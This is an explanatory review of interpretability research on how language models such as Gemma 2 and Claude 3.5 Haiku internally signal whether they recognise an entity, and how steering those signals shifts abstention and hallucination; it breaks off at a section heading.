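# How Language Models Represent Whether They Know an Answer, and What Happens When Those Signals Are Steered

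## Background: hallucination, abstention, and how a model's internal state is read and changed

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one piece at a time, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step. Unless it can search the web or read a document, the facts in its answers come from its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The model follows the same procedure whether or not its parameters hold the fact needed to answer the question.

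A language model asked when the American basketball player LeBron James was born will usually give the right date (30 December 1984), because thousands of web pages carry it. If the model is asked the same question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, there is no right date to give. It can reply that it has no information about such a player, or it can make up a date as fluently as it gave James's. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used both names in *Do I Know This Entity?*, in their work on Gemma 2, a family of models from Google.

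A model can respond to a question with a correct answer, an abstention or a hallucination. Abstention means declining to answer because the model lacks the knowledge or because the question has no answer. Ferrando and colleagues call this knowledge refusal. A hallucination is a false or invented answer that the model presents as fact. In a safety refusal, the model declines a request because it classifies the request as harmful, whatever it knows about the subject.

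Researchers often use "hallucination" more loosely. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from openly expressed uncertainty, and four reported that their own work had done so. Openly uncertain replies, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1984", warn the reader in a way that a flat "1984" does not. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, the detection methods flagged openly uncertain replies more often than hallucinations.

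### Why models guess

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to give the actual next piece a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next piece.

Suppose a document names an obscure player and continues "was born in the city of". A city almost always follows, because people who write biographical sentences tend to know the fact. A model with no information about the player might spread its probability evenly over fifty plausible cities. If the right one is among them, it gets 2%, and the penalty is 3.9. If the model instead puts 90% on an admission of ignorance and splits the other 10% evenly among the fifty cities, the right city gets 0.2%, and the penalty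 rises to 6.2. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards a plausible guess, even when the guess will usually be wrong.

Later training stages, called fine-tuning, turn this base model into a chat model. Developers can include examples in which the right response is to decline. Ferrando and colleagues cite the technical report on Gemma 2, whose developers found that data encouraging such refusals improved factuality scores, and similar documentation for Meta's Llama 3.1. Developers have to match the examples to what the particular model doesn't know. A model trained to decline questions it would have answered correctly will over-abstain, and training it to give answers it had no way of knowing may teach it to make things up.

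How developers score answers also affects whether a model does better by guessing or abstaining. Suppose a model has a chance p of guessing an answer correctly. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is never worse. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing scores an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is better than abstaining only when p is above one half.

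AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has a penalty of this kind. It consists of 3,000 open-answer questions, which models answer without tools, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out. The subjects include law, health, business and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a net score that rewards correct answers, penalises hallucinations and leaves abstentions unpunished. It also gives a hallucination rate, with an unusual denominator:

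hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The rate thus measures how often the model guessed wrongly instead of abstaining on the questions it did not answer correctly.

This rate varies widely among current models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model.

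The 4% depends on which questions are in the test. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for the same model on an older version. Artificial Analysis (2026) then removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and fixed ambiguous or faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's result changed only from 51% to 50%, so there is a wide gap between the two models on both versions.

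The table shows the rates alongside accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. The false-answer column is calculated from those two figures. For example, GPT-6 Astra failed to answer 37% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 51% of those, which is about 19% of the whole test.

| Model and month (2026) | Correct | Hallucination rate | False answers, share of all questions | Net score |
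|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | 50% | 15% | about 8% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 63% | 51% | about 19% | 43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, October | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |

In September, Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same net score but differed in coverage, the share of questions a model answers. Leaving partial answers aside, GPT-6 Astra answered about 82% of the questions and Argon about 58%. Argon's lower accuracy could mean that it has learned fewer of the facts, or that it abstained on some questions it would have got right. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct, and finding out would require a second run in which Argon had to answer every question.

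### Reading an internal state

If a chat model declines the question about Wilson Brown but answers the one about LeBron James, something in its computation must differ between the two. Most research on this difference uses small open-weight models, such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, whose parameters anyone can download. Outsiders cannot inspect GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon this way, so researchers have described the internals of few of the leading models on AA-Omniscience.

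A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. The running list for each token is called the residual stream, and researchers usually use "internal state" to mean its contents at one token and one layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, each list has 2,304 numbers and passes through 26 layers. Parts of each layer called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the state at the last token of a name can reflect the name and the text before it, but not the text after it.

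A direction is a fixed list of numbers with as many entries as the state. Much of this research relies on the hypothesis that models represent properties of the text as directions, so that how far a state extends along the right direction measures how strongly the property is present. This measurement, called a projection, is calculated by scaling the direction d to length 1, multiplying it entry by entry with the state x, and adding up the products, written x · d.

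The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference in means. For example, a model's state might have only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) over many prompts about famous players and (1, 1) over many prompts about invented players. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The projection onto d is 6.4 for the famous average and 1.4 for the invented average. If a new prompt produces the state (3, 1), its projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is closer to the invented average than to the famous one.

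A probe is a simple classifier that does the same job. Researchers train it on states with known labels, such as "the model's answer was right" and "the model's answer was wrong", and it learns how much weight to give each number in the state. In the toy model, a cut-off at 3.9, halfway between the two averages, is a crude probe.

Papers often grade a probe or other detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose that wrong answers are the positive cases, and that a detector gives three wrong answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two correct answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it does not depend on a cut-off, but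 it does not show how many correct answers a user would lose by blocking every answer above a particular score.

Probes and differences in means need labels, so they find only what the researcher already had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It is a separate small network that learns to rewrite states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ a_j d_j + b

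Each entry j of the dictionary is a latent, also called a feature. It has a fixed direction d_j and an activation a_j, which is zero for most latents on any given token; b is a constant offset. Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public set that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. To compute the activations, these SAEs multiply the state by a matrix, add a constant and set every result below a learned threshold to zero. Their training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a multiple of the number of active latents, and the second term keeps the sum short. Training doesn't specify what each latent should represent, so researchers infer this afterwards from the texts that activate it. Ferrando and colleagues found some latents that are active almost only on names Gemma 2 can recall facts about, and others that are active almost only on names it can't.

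An SAE latent's activation can differ from the projection on its direction. Suppose the toy model's dictionary contains d_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and d_2 = (1, 0), with no offset. Then (3, 1) is exactly 1.25 d_1 + 2.25 d_2, so the first latent's activation is 1.25, but the projection on its direction is 2.6. The projection is larger because the two directions overlap, and part of the 2.6 comes from the second latent's term. Many directions overlap in a dictionary with thousands of entries, so two papers that measure "the same" direction by these two methods can report different strengths for it.

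### Changing an internal state

Reading a model's internal state shows that it contains some information, but not whether later layers use that information. Researchers usually investigate this by changing the state and watching the output.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x → x + αd

The number α sets the strength and sign of the change. With α = 5, the toy state (3, 1) becomes (3, 1) + (3, 4) = (6, 5), and its projection on d rises from 2.6 to 7.6. With α = −5, the state becomes (0, −3), and the projection falls to −2.4. Raising an SAE latent's activation by α has the same effect as adding α times that latent's direction, because the activation multiplies the direction.

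Ablation removes a direction d from the state x by subtracting the projection times the direction, x − (x · d)d, which here gives (3, 1) − 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08). The result has a projection of 0 onto d, and the part of the state at right angles to d is unchanged. Ablating an SAE latent removes less. It subtracts only the latent's own contribution, 1.25 d_1, and leaves (2.25, 0), which still has a projection of 1.35.

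Researchers can also build the ablation into the model's parameters. Ferrando and colleagues replaced every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − W dᵀd, where d is a row of numbers and dᵀ is the same numbers as a column. After this edit, none of those matrices can write anything along d at any token. Steering, by contrast, is usually applied only at specific tokens. Ferrando and colleagues steered at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction.

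The results of such experiments need careful interpretation because an intervention can push the model's state beyond its usual values. In the toy example, ablation sets the projection to zero, below the average of 1.4 for invented players, and steering raises it to 7.6, above the average of 6.4 for famous players. Whether either value falls outside the natural range, meaning the values that occur on ordinary inputs without intervention, depends on how widely ordinary states scatter around those averages. The push can be very large in real experiments. Ferrando and colleagues used values of α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the whole residual-stream state at the layers concerned. A push of that size may make a model behave in ways that no normal prompt would.

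The other difficulty is that steering can change unrelated properties. If the model represents one of these along (1, 0), steering along d with α = 5 moves its reading from 3 to 6. Only readings along directions at right angles to d stay unchanged. A common control is to steer along random directions with the same strength, which shows how much of the change in behaviour any intervention of that size would have caused.

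### Two early studies

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tested whether models have a usable estimate of their own knowledge, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, the model proposed an answer and then judged whether it was true, and the researchers measured the probability it gave to "True". In another, they trained models to predict, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer correctly. The predictions were good on the kinds of question used in training and carried over partly to new kinds, where the probabilities were less reliable. The predicted probabilities also rose when the prompt included a document with relevant information.

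In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave models true and false statements on topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, recorded the models' internal states, and trained a small network to tell from those states whether a statement was true. To check that the network hadn't just learned about particular subjects, they tested it on a topic left out of its training. It was right 71% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title, because the models were mostly reading sentences that the researchers had supplied. A state that separates true sentences from false ones doesn't necessarily show whether a model would have produced the falsehood itself, let alone whether it would have declined to answer.

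More recently, Kim and colleagues found that signals from a model's internal states were more informative than signals from its output for persistent errors, which no rewording of the question corrects.

### Five things that "knowing" can mean

To write that a model "knows" something can mean any of five things, and ordinary cases pull them apart.

A name can be familiar to a model even if the model hasn't stored the fact in question. LeBron James is a very familiar name, but a model probably hasn't stored the name of his first dentist. A model can also guess a player's nationality correctly from an unfamiliar surname, if the surname points strongly enough to one country. A signal that tracks familiar names is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to known facts.

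Whether a model counts as knowing a fact depends on how it is asked. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and settings. If the model answered any version correctly, they counted the knowledge as accessible and called the original error a semantic illusion. If it gave a committed wrong answer to every version, they called the error a confabulation. If it never answered correctly but expressed doubt at least once, they counted the case as uncertainty. The labels settled after about ten paraphrases. Further paraphrases can still produce a correct answer, so the confabulation rate is only an upper limit on how often the knowledge is inaccessible.

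Confidence is the model's internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and researchers often measure it by the probability the model assigns to that answer. It can be high for a false answer, for instance when many training documents repeat the same mistake, and modest for a fact the model usually gets right.

Verbal uncertainty is the amount of doubt that an answer's words express. This can differ from the probability the model gives the answer. For example, a model can write "definitely" in front of a date to which it gave a probability of 30%. The difference is easy to miss in the literature because "confident" sometimes describes only the wording. Kim and colleagues call a response confident when it contains no explicit expression of uncertainty.

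The decision to decline comes last. Two models with the same facts and confidence can differ in how much confidence they require before answering, and fine-tuning can change that threshold. A prompt can also change it, since an instruction to always answer may lead a model to invent a birthday for Wilson Brown instead of abstaining, even though the instruction alters none of the model's parameters.

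## Features for known and unknown entities

Of these properties, a name's familiarity is the easiest to look for inside a model, because the model has processed the whole name before it starts to answer. Ferrando and colleagues searched Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B for SAE latents that, at the last token of a name, separate names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They then steered with the latents that best separated the two groups.

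### Labelling names as known or unknown

The researchers needed many labelled names for the search, so they took 34,734 entries from Wikidata, a free database of facts: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. Wikidata lists attributes for each entry, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. The researchers turned these into unfinished sentences, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the base model complete them. A program then compared each completion with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling.

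A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded names with exactly one right. The labels depend on the model, so a minor player from the 1950s might be unknown to Gemma 2 2B but known to a larger model.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels will be wrong. A model can correctly guess attributes of a film it has no information about. It can also have plenty of information about a player and still miss the few attributes tested. The number of attributes also affects the labels. Suppose a model has no information about a name but has a 20% chance of guessing each attribute. It will get two or more right 10% of the time with three attributes, as for players, and 34% of the time with six, as for films. The real chances vary, since a film's genre is much easier to guess than its running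 time, but a film probably qualifies as "known" more easily than a player does.

Discarding the middle cases removes some of these errors, because a single lucky guess drops a name from the data instead of putting it in the wrong group. It also makes the task easier, because names about which the model remembers exactly one fact are probably the hardest to classify, and results on this dataset don't cover them.

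### Choosing two latents

The researchers used half of the names for the search and kept 40% for testing and 10% for tuning. For every latent in every layer, they counted how often it fired (had an activation above zero) on the last token of known names and of unknown names. The difference is the latent's separation score:

s_known = share of known names on which it fires − share of unknown names on which it fires

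A latent that fires on 70% of known names and 5% of unknown ones has a score of 0.65. The researchers subtracted the known rate from the unknown rate to find latents that mark unknown names.

They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score. A latent that scores 0.6 on all four types therefore ranks above one that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.2 on cities, even though the second has a higher average (0.725). This rule favours a latent that tracks familiarity in general over one that tracks, say, famous entertainers.

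The researchers also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. The known-entity latent is the remaining latent with the highest minimum score for known names, and the unknown-entity latent is the one with the highest minimum score for unknown names.

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) list these latents in Gemma 2 2B as number 7,957 in the layer 13 dictionary and number 11,898 in the layer 15 dictionary. Both layers are near the middle of the model's 26. Separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The best minimum score per layer also rises towards the middle, so the latents that work for all four types are concentrated there, while those in early layers are weaker and more specialised. Ferrando and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1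 8B.

A search over thousands of latents per layer will find some that score well by luck, so their performance on new names matters. On 800 names from the test set, Che and Li measured an AUROC of 0.874 for the known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent. If a latent is read only as on or off, and ties count as half, the AUROC equals (1 + s)/2, where s is the separation score. An AUROC of 0.745 then corresponds roughly to a separation score of 0.49, which a latent would get by firing on, for example, 55% of unknown names and 6% of known ones. The unknown-entity latent is informative, but using it alone to flag unfamiliar names would produce many mistakes.

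### Altered names and new songs

Small changes to a name can switch which latent is active. The known-entity latent is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". "Turquoise" and "submarine" are ordinary words, so the model must be combining the parts of the title before the latent fires. Ferrando and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often an altered name goes undetected.

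A more systematic check used 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which the models should not have met in training.

| Share of new songs on which it fires | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | 76% | 55% | 53% |
| Known-entity latent | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |

The rates differ in the expected direction in all three models, but the unknown-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B did not fire on almost half of the songs, and neither latent fired on at least 41% of them. A new song can share its title with an older one or with a common phrase, which may explain some of the misses. The researchers acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data.

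Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the latents track how predictable a token is rather than whether the entity is familiar. The two are easy to confuse because a model trained on text about the film will give "Men" a high probability after "12 Angry", while the last token of an obscure name usually gets a low probability. A latent that responded only to improbable tokens would therefore look like a detector of unknown names. The researchers ran the models on ordinary web text and compared each latent's activation with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were close to zero, at 0.067 for the known-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B and 0.000 for its unknown-entity latent.

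That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the unknown-entity latent fires on only 0.5% of tokens. Suppose token probabilities average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a latent fires with equal strength on 0.5% of tokens, all with probabilities near zero. Even though this latent fires only on very surprising tokens, its correlation with token probability would be only about −0.09. A measured correlation of zero still counts against the simple explanation. But the researchers also found that the unknown-entity latent tends to fire on tokens with somewhat lower probabilities than usual, so surprise may be part of what it tracks. A sharper test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens were equally predictable.

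The latents often track some property of the name rather than of the fact in question. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the words that specify the attribute come after the title, so they can't affect the state at the title's last token. The latent therefore has the same activation there whether the rest of the sentence is about the director or a more obscure fact. In "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", the attribute comes first and could influence the state, but the researchers chose these latents for how well they separate known names from unknown ones. For wrong answers, they looked for a different latent at a token after the end of the question.

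### Steering the chat model

Ferrando and colleagues found the latents in the base model but tested their effect on abstention in the chat model, since developers train chat models to decline when they lack information. They turned the unfinished sentences into questions and tested a sample of 100 about unknown entities. They counted abstentions by searching the replies for common phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

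Without steering, Gemma 2 2B abstained on some but not all questions of each type. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention to almost 100% for players, films, cities and songs, while steering with the known-entity latent lowered it slightly. Both used a strength of about twice the length of the residual-stream state. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

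In one example from Ferrando and colleagues, the chat model correctly said that LeBron James was born in Akron, Ohio. When steered with the unknown-entity latent, it replied, "I'm not able to provide real-time information, including personal details like birthplaces." This is over-abstention, and the stated reason is false, since the model had already given the birthplace without access to real-time information. In the opposite experiment, the model declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, an invented person, but when steered with the known-entity latent, it described him as a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994.

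The replies also depend on the steering strength, but stronger steering does not always lead to abstention. Leo Barnhorst is a basketball player unknown to Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the chat model gave his birthplace as Berlin. With the unknown-entity latent at strengths of 200, 300 and 400, it abstained. At 500 it made a new false statement, calling him a professional soccer player. At 600 it abstained again, and at 800 it produced stray characters and changed his name to Barnhart. This is a single question, but 500 is within the range of 400 to 550 used in the main experiment.

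Che and Li repeated the main experiment with 400 questions about unknown entities at a steering strength of 400. They used a language model to judge the replies, which can catch abstentions that a list of phrases would miss. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%, an increase of 46 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40.5 to 51.5), and it rose for every type of entity. The effect is large and reproducible, although the abstention rate was lower than the original "almost 100%". Differences in the questions, steering strength and counting method may all have contributed to the gap. Che and Li also found that changes within the latent's natural range barely affected abstention, so it is unclear how much the model relies on the latent without steering.

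Ferrando and colleagues also removed the unknown-entity direction from the chat model's weights, and the model then abstained much less often on questions about unknown entities. There were therefore many abstentions to remove, so a lack of them does not explain why the known-entity latent had only a small effect.

The weight edit adds to the evidence from steering because it removes a signal instead of adding a very large one. But it removes the direction at every token and in every layer, including whatever other latents contribute to it, so it may disrupt much more than the recognition of names. The researchers ran random controls for the steering but not for the weight edit, so it is hard to say how much abstention would fall if they removed a different direction from the same layer.

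The effects were similar but weaker in the two larger models. Llama 3.1 8B already abstained often on unknown entities without steering, so the researchers also tested questions about known ones. Abstention rose when they added the unknown-entity direction and fell when they removed that direction from the weights. Steering with Llama's known-entity latent did not reduce abstention. The claim that a known-entity latent can make a model hallucinate when it would otherwise have declined to answer therefore rests mainly on a slight average effect in Gemma and the Wilson Brown example.

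### Less attention to the name

To explain how the latents might affect recall, Ferrando and colleagues first traced how Gemma 2 retrieves a fact. They used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. In one run the model completes "LeBron James joined the" and favours "Lakers". In the other it completes "Wilson Brown joined the" and leans towards "Warriors". If copying the state at a particular token and layer from the first run into the second shifts the output towards "Lakers", that state carries information about James that the model can use.

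The experiment suggested two stages, consistent with earlier findings in other models. Attention heads in early layers gather the parts of the name into its last token. Heads in later layers then read attributes from that token and carry them to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. One such head in layer 18 promotes words like "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "Reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

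These later heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. An attention head gives each earlier token a matching score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = exp(score_i) / Σ exp(score_j)

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, and the last token of the name has a score of 2 while the other nine score 0. The name token then gets 45% of the head's attention. If its score drops to 0, it gets 10%, and much less information about the name reaches the end of the prompt. The score depends partly on the residual stream at the name token, so adding a direction there can raise or lower the score.

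As this account predicts, steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced attention to the name, even for known entities, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it for unknown ones. In the comparison across models, the researchers used a strength of 100 for the Gemma models, about a quarter or less of the strength in the abstention experiments. Changing attention therefore does not require steering as strong as that used to produce near-total abstention.

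They compared each result with ten random latents, over 100 prompts. The known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than all ten random latents in both Gemma models, and more than seven of the ten in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama. In Gemma 2 9B it did so for only one of the ten, though the second-best unknown-entity latent did so for nine. The mechanism is therefore well supported in Gemma 2 2B and Llama, but the evidence in Gemma 2 9B depends on which latent is used.

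Reduced attention could account for the missing fact, but it does not yet explain why the model abstains. The attention experiments used unfinished sentences, and a model that retrieves nothing about Wilson Brown can still finish the sentence with a guess. Some other mechanism must turn the missing fact, or the unknown-entity signal itself, into abstention. The paper does not test whether restoring attention to the name would undo the abstention that steering causes.

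### Why latents from the base model affect the chat model

The SAEs and the known and unknown labels in these experiments came from the base versions of Gemma 2, but the chat version's tendency to decline to answer comes at least partly from fine-tuning. Ferrando and colleagues argue that fine-tuning repurposed a mechanism the base models already had.

Tracking whether a name is familiar plausibly helps a base model predict text. To keep its training loss low, the model should put most of the probability on Akron for LeBron James's birthplace, but spread it over many cities for an obscure player's. Later, when developers train the model on examples of declining to answer, linking the existing familiarity signal to phrases like "I don't have information about" may take a smaller change than building a new detector.

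Two of the observations fit this account. Che and Li tested the latents in the chat model, so their AUROC figures show that the latents still separate known from unknown names after fine-tuning. The steering results show that the chat model's later layers can turn the unknown-entity direction into abstention. Neither shows how fine-tuning made that connection. To find out, researchers would need to follow the direction's effect through successive stages of fine-tuning, or train two copies of a base model, one with examples of abstention and one without, and steer both.

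### Detection in other experiments and models

Other researchers have found signals for unfamiliar names with different methods. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions, half of them about invented entities such as the country of Norlandia. A probe separated the real entities from the invented ones perfectly from layer 5 on. One SAE latent in layer 22 fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones.

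Perfect detection is less impressive on names like these, because they look invented. The length of the name token's initial vector, before any layer had updated it, was enough to classify 83% of the entities correctly. No facts have been recalled at that point, so the spelling of the names must reveal much of the answer. In a more informative comparison, between common and obscure real entities, a single attention head in layer 9 reached an AUROC of 0.993, so the signal does not depend entirely on made-up spellings. Galeone and colleagues also amplified the layer 22 latent by up to 50 times and saw no change in abstention, which shows that a latent can detect unfamiliar names well without being useful for steering.

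The largest model in these replications is Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino trained an SAE on it and looked for latents that separate known from unknown entities across types. The best latent, in layer 31, had an AUROC of 0.814 (95% confidence interval 0.731 to 0.898), and the signal was again strongest in the middle layers. Steering with that latent alone did not improve the model's decisions about when to decline to answer.

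Vicentino compared the latent with simpler detectors. A probe scored 0.887 and a difference in means scored 0.859, both at least as good as the latent, though the differences from the latent were within statistical error. Detecting unfamiliar names therefore does not require an SAE. The advantage of an SAE is that it breaks the model's state into separate parts that researchers can inspect and name, whereas a probe may combine several properties that happen to predict the label.

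### Other languages

Ferrando and colleagues used only English prompts. Later work on other languages used probes instead of their latents, so it tests whether models have a similar signal across languages, but not whether the same latents represent it.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) compared Polish and English in four sizes of Bielik (a model family adapted to Polish) and two of Google's Gemma 4. The researchers trained a probe to separate known entities from invented ones using questions in one language, then applied it to questions in the other. It kept 96% to 101% of the AUROC it had within a single language. For separating known entities from obscure real ones, the range was 92% to 100%.

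Those figures make the transfer look easier than it is, because each name was spelled the same in both languages and the probe had already seen it in training. When the researchers tested on new names as well as a new language, the Bielik models still kept 98% to 100% of the AUROC, but the Gemma 4 models kept only 74% to 93%. Because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, keeping only 74% is a large loss. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 in its own language would fall to 0.67, less than half of its original advantage over guessing.

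*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025), from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, studied whole questions instead of names. It probed models' internal states as they processed answerable and unanswerable questions in several languages, and found the signal distinguishing the two in the middle to middle-upper layers for each language. The differences between languages had a linear structure, which the researchers used to transfer the signal from one language to another without further training. Fine-tuning on translations of question pairs also improved the models' recognition of what they did and didn't know.

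A harder test for the original latents would use names written in different scripts. Writing "LeBron James" in Chinese or Arabic characters gives the model entirely different tokens, and a model may recall many facts about a player from one spelling but almost none from another. If the unknown-entity latent tracks whether the model can recall facts from the name as written, it should activate on the unfamiliar spelling and not on the familiar one.

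## The default "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Gemma 2 experiments showed that unfamiliar names receive less attention, but not how a model comes to decline when it lacks a fact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed a mechanism for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In their account, the conversation format activates features that favour declining, and features for familiar people and topics suppress those "can't answer" features. The researchers worked at Anthropic and had access to the model's internals. Other groups don't have that access, so they can only look for the same mechanism in open models.

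### What an attribution graph shows

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model to produce one token of a response. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on them, and the candidate output tokens. The number on each edge shows how much one node raised or lowered another.

To draw such graphs, the researchers needed features that represent steps in the computation. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes each token's state separately. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features to reproduce what the MLPs compute. They replaced the MLPs with these features and kept the original model's attention patterns for the prompt being studied.

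Fixing the attention patterns let the researchers split a feature's input into contributions from earlier nodes. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one node, +3 from another and −2 from a third, and is active when the total is above zero. The graph shows three edges with those values, and the negative edge is inhibitory. The researchers then removed the least important nodes and grouped the remaining features by hand under labels such as "can't answer", "unknown name" and "known answer".

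These graphs don't show why an attention head attended to a particular token, so they could not have revealed the change in attention that Ferrando and colleagues found when they steered Gemma 2. The transcoder also reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. The researchers add the difference back as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but have no known meaning.

A graph also normally omits inactive features. This omission matters more for abstention, because inactive "can't answer" features may be why a model answers a question. The researchers therefore compared prompts about known and unknown people and included features that were active on only one of them.

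Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing the features in the original model.

### Why the model declines for Batkin and answers for Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with an invented name, Michael Batkin. When they gave it the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When the prompt was instead a user asking an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it responded with an apology that it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. The model's parameters were the same both times, so the difference must come from the prompt.

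The graph for "I", the first token of the apology, contains two competing routes. In one, features related to sports raise the probability of naming a sport. In the other, features that are active in almost any conversation with a user activate the "can't answer" features, which raise the probability of "I". The second route is stronger, so the model outputs "I". In other texts, the "can't answer" features are active where the assistant questions the premise of a question or says that it lacks information.

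The "unknown name" features strengthen the second route. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate them, and they in turn activate the "can't answer" features. Their label is less certain than the others because they are consistently active on surnames, and the researchers inferred from their connections in the graph that they represent unfamiliarity.

In the graph for Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate a group of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active when a user asks about something the model probably knows. Both the Jordan features and the "known answer" group inhibit the "can't answer" features. The "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups are at 10% or less of their activation on the Batkin question. The Jordan features also support the answer "Basketball", as does a general tendency to name a sport after the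 word "sport".

To use invented numbers, suppose the conversation format contributes +5 to the "can't answer" features on both questions. On the Batkin question, "unknown name" adds +3, so the total is 8 and the features activate. On the Jordan question, "unknown name" adds almost nothing and the "known answer" group contributes −9, so the total is about −4 and the features stay inactive.

A mechanism of this kind would treat every name as unfamiliar until something more specific inhibits that signal, so it would not need to detect ignorance directly. Training would only have to build connections for the names the model knows. The model can't learn a separate response to every unfamiliar name because there are too many of them.

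*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes declining to answer as Claude's default behaviour. The direct evidence is narrower, consisting of positive connections from conversation features to "can't answer" features in a few graphs. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, but don't guarantee that it operates elsewhere. Researchers could test how general the default is by measuring the "can't answer" features at the start of the reply to thousands of varied requests, including ones such as "write a poem" that don't ask for a fact.

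### Changing the features in both directions

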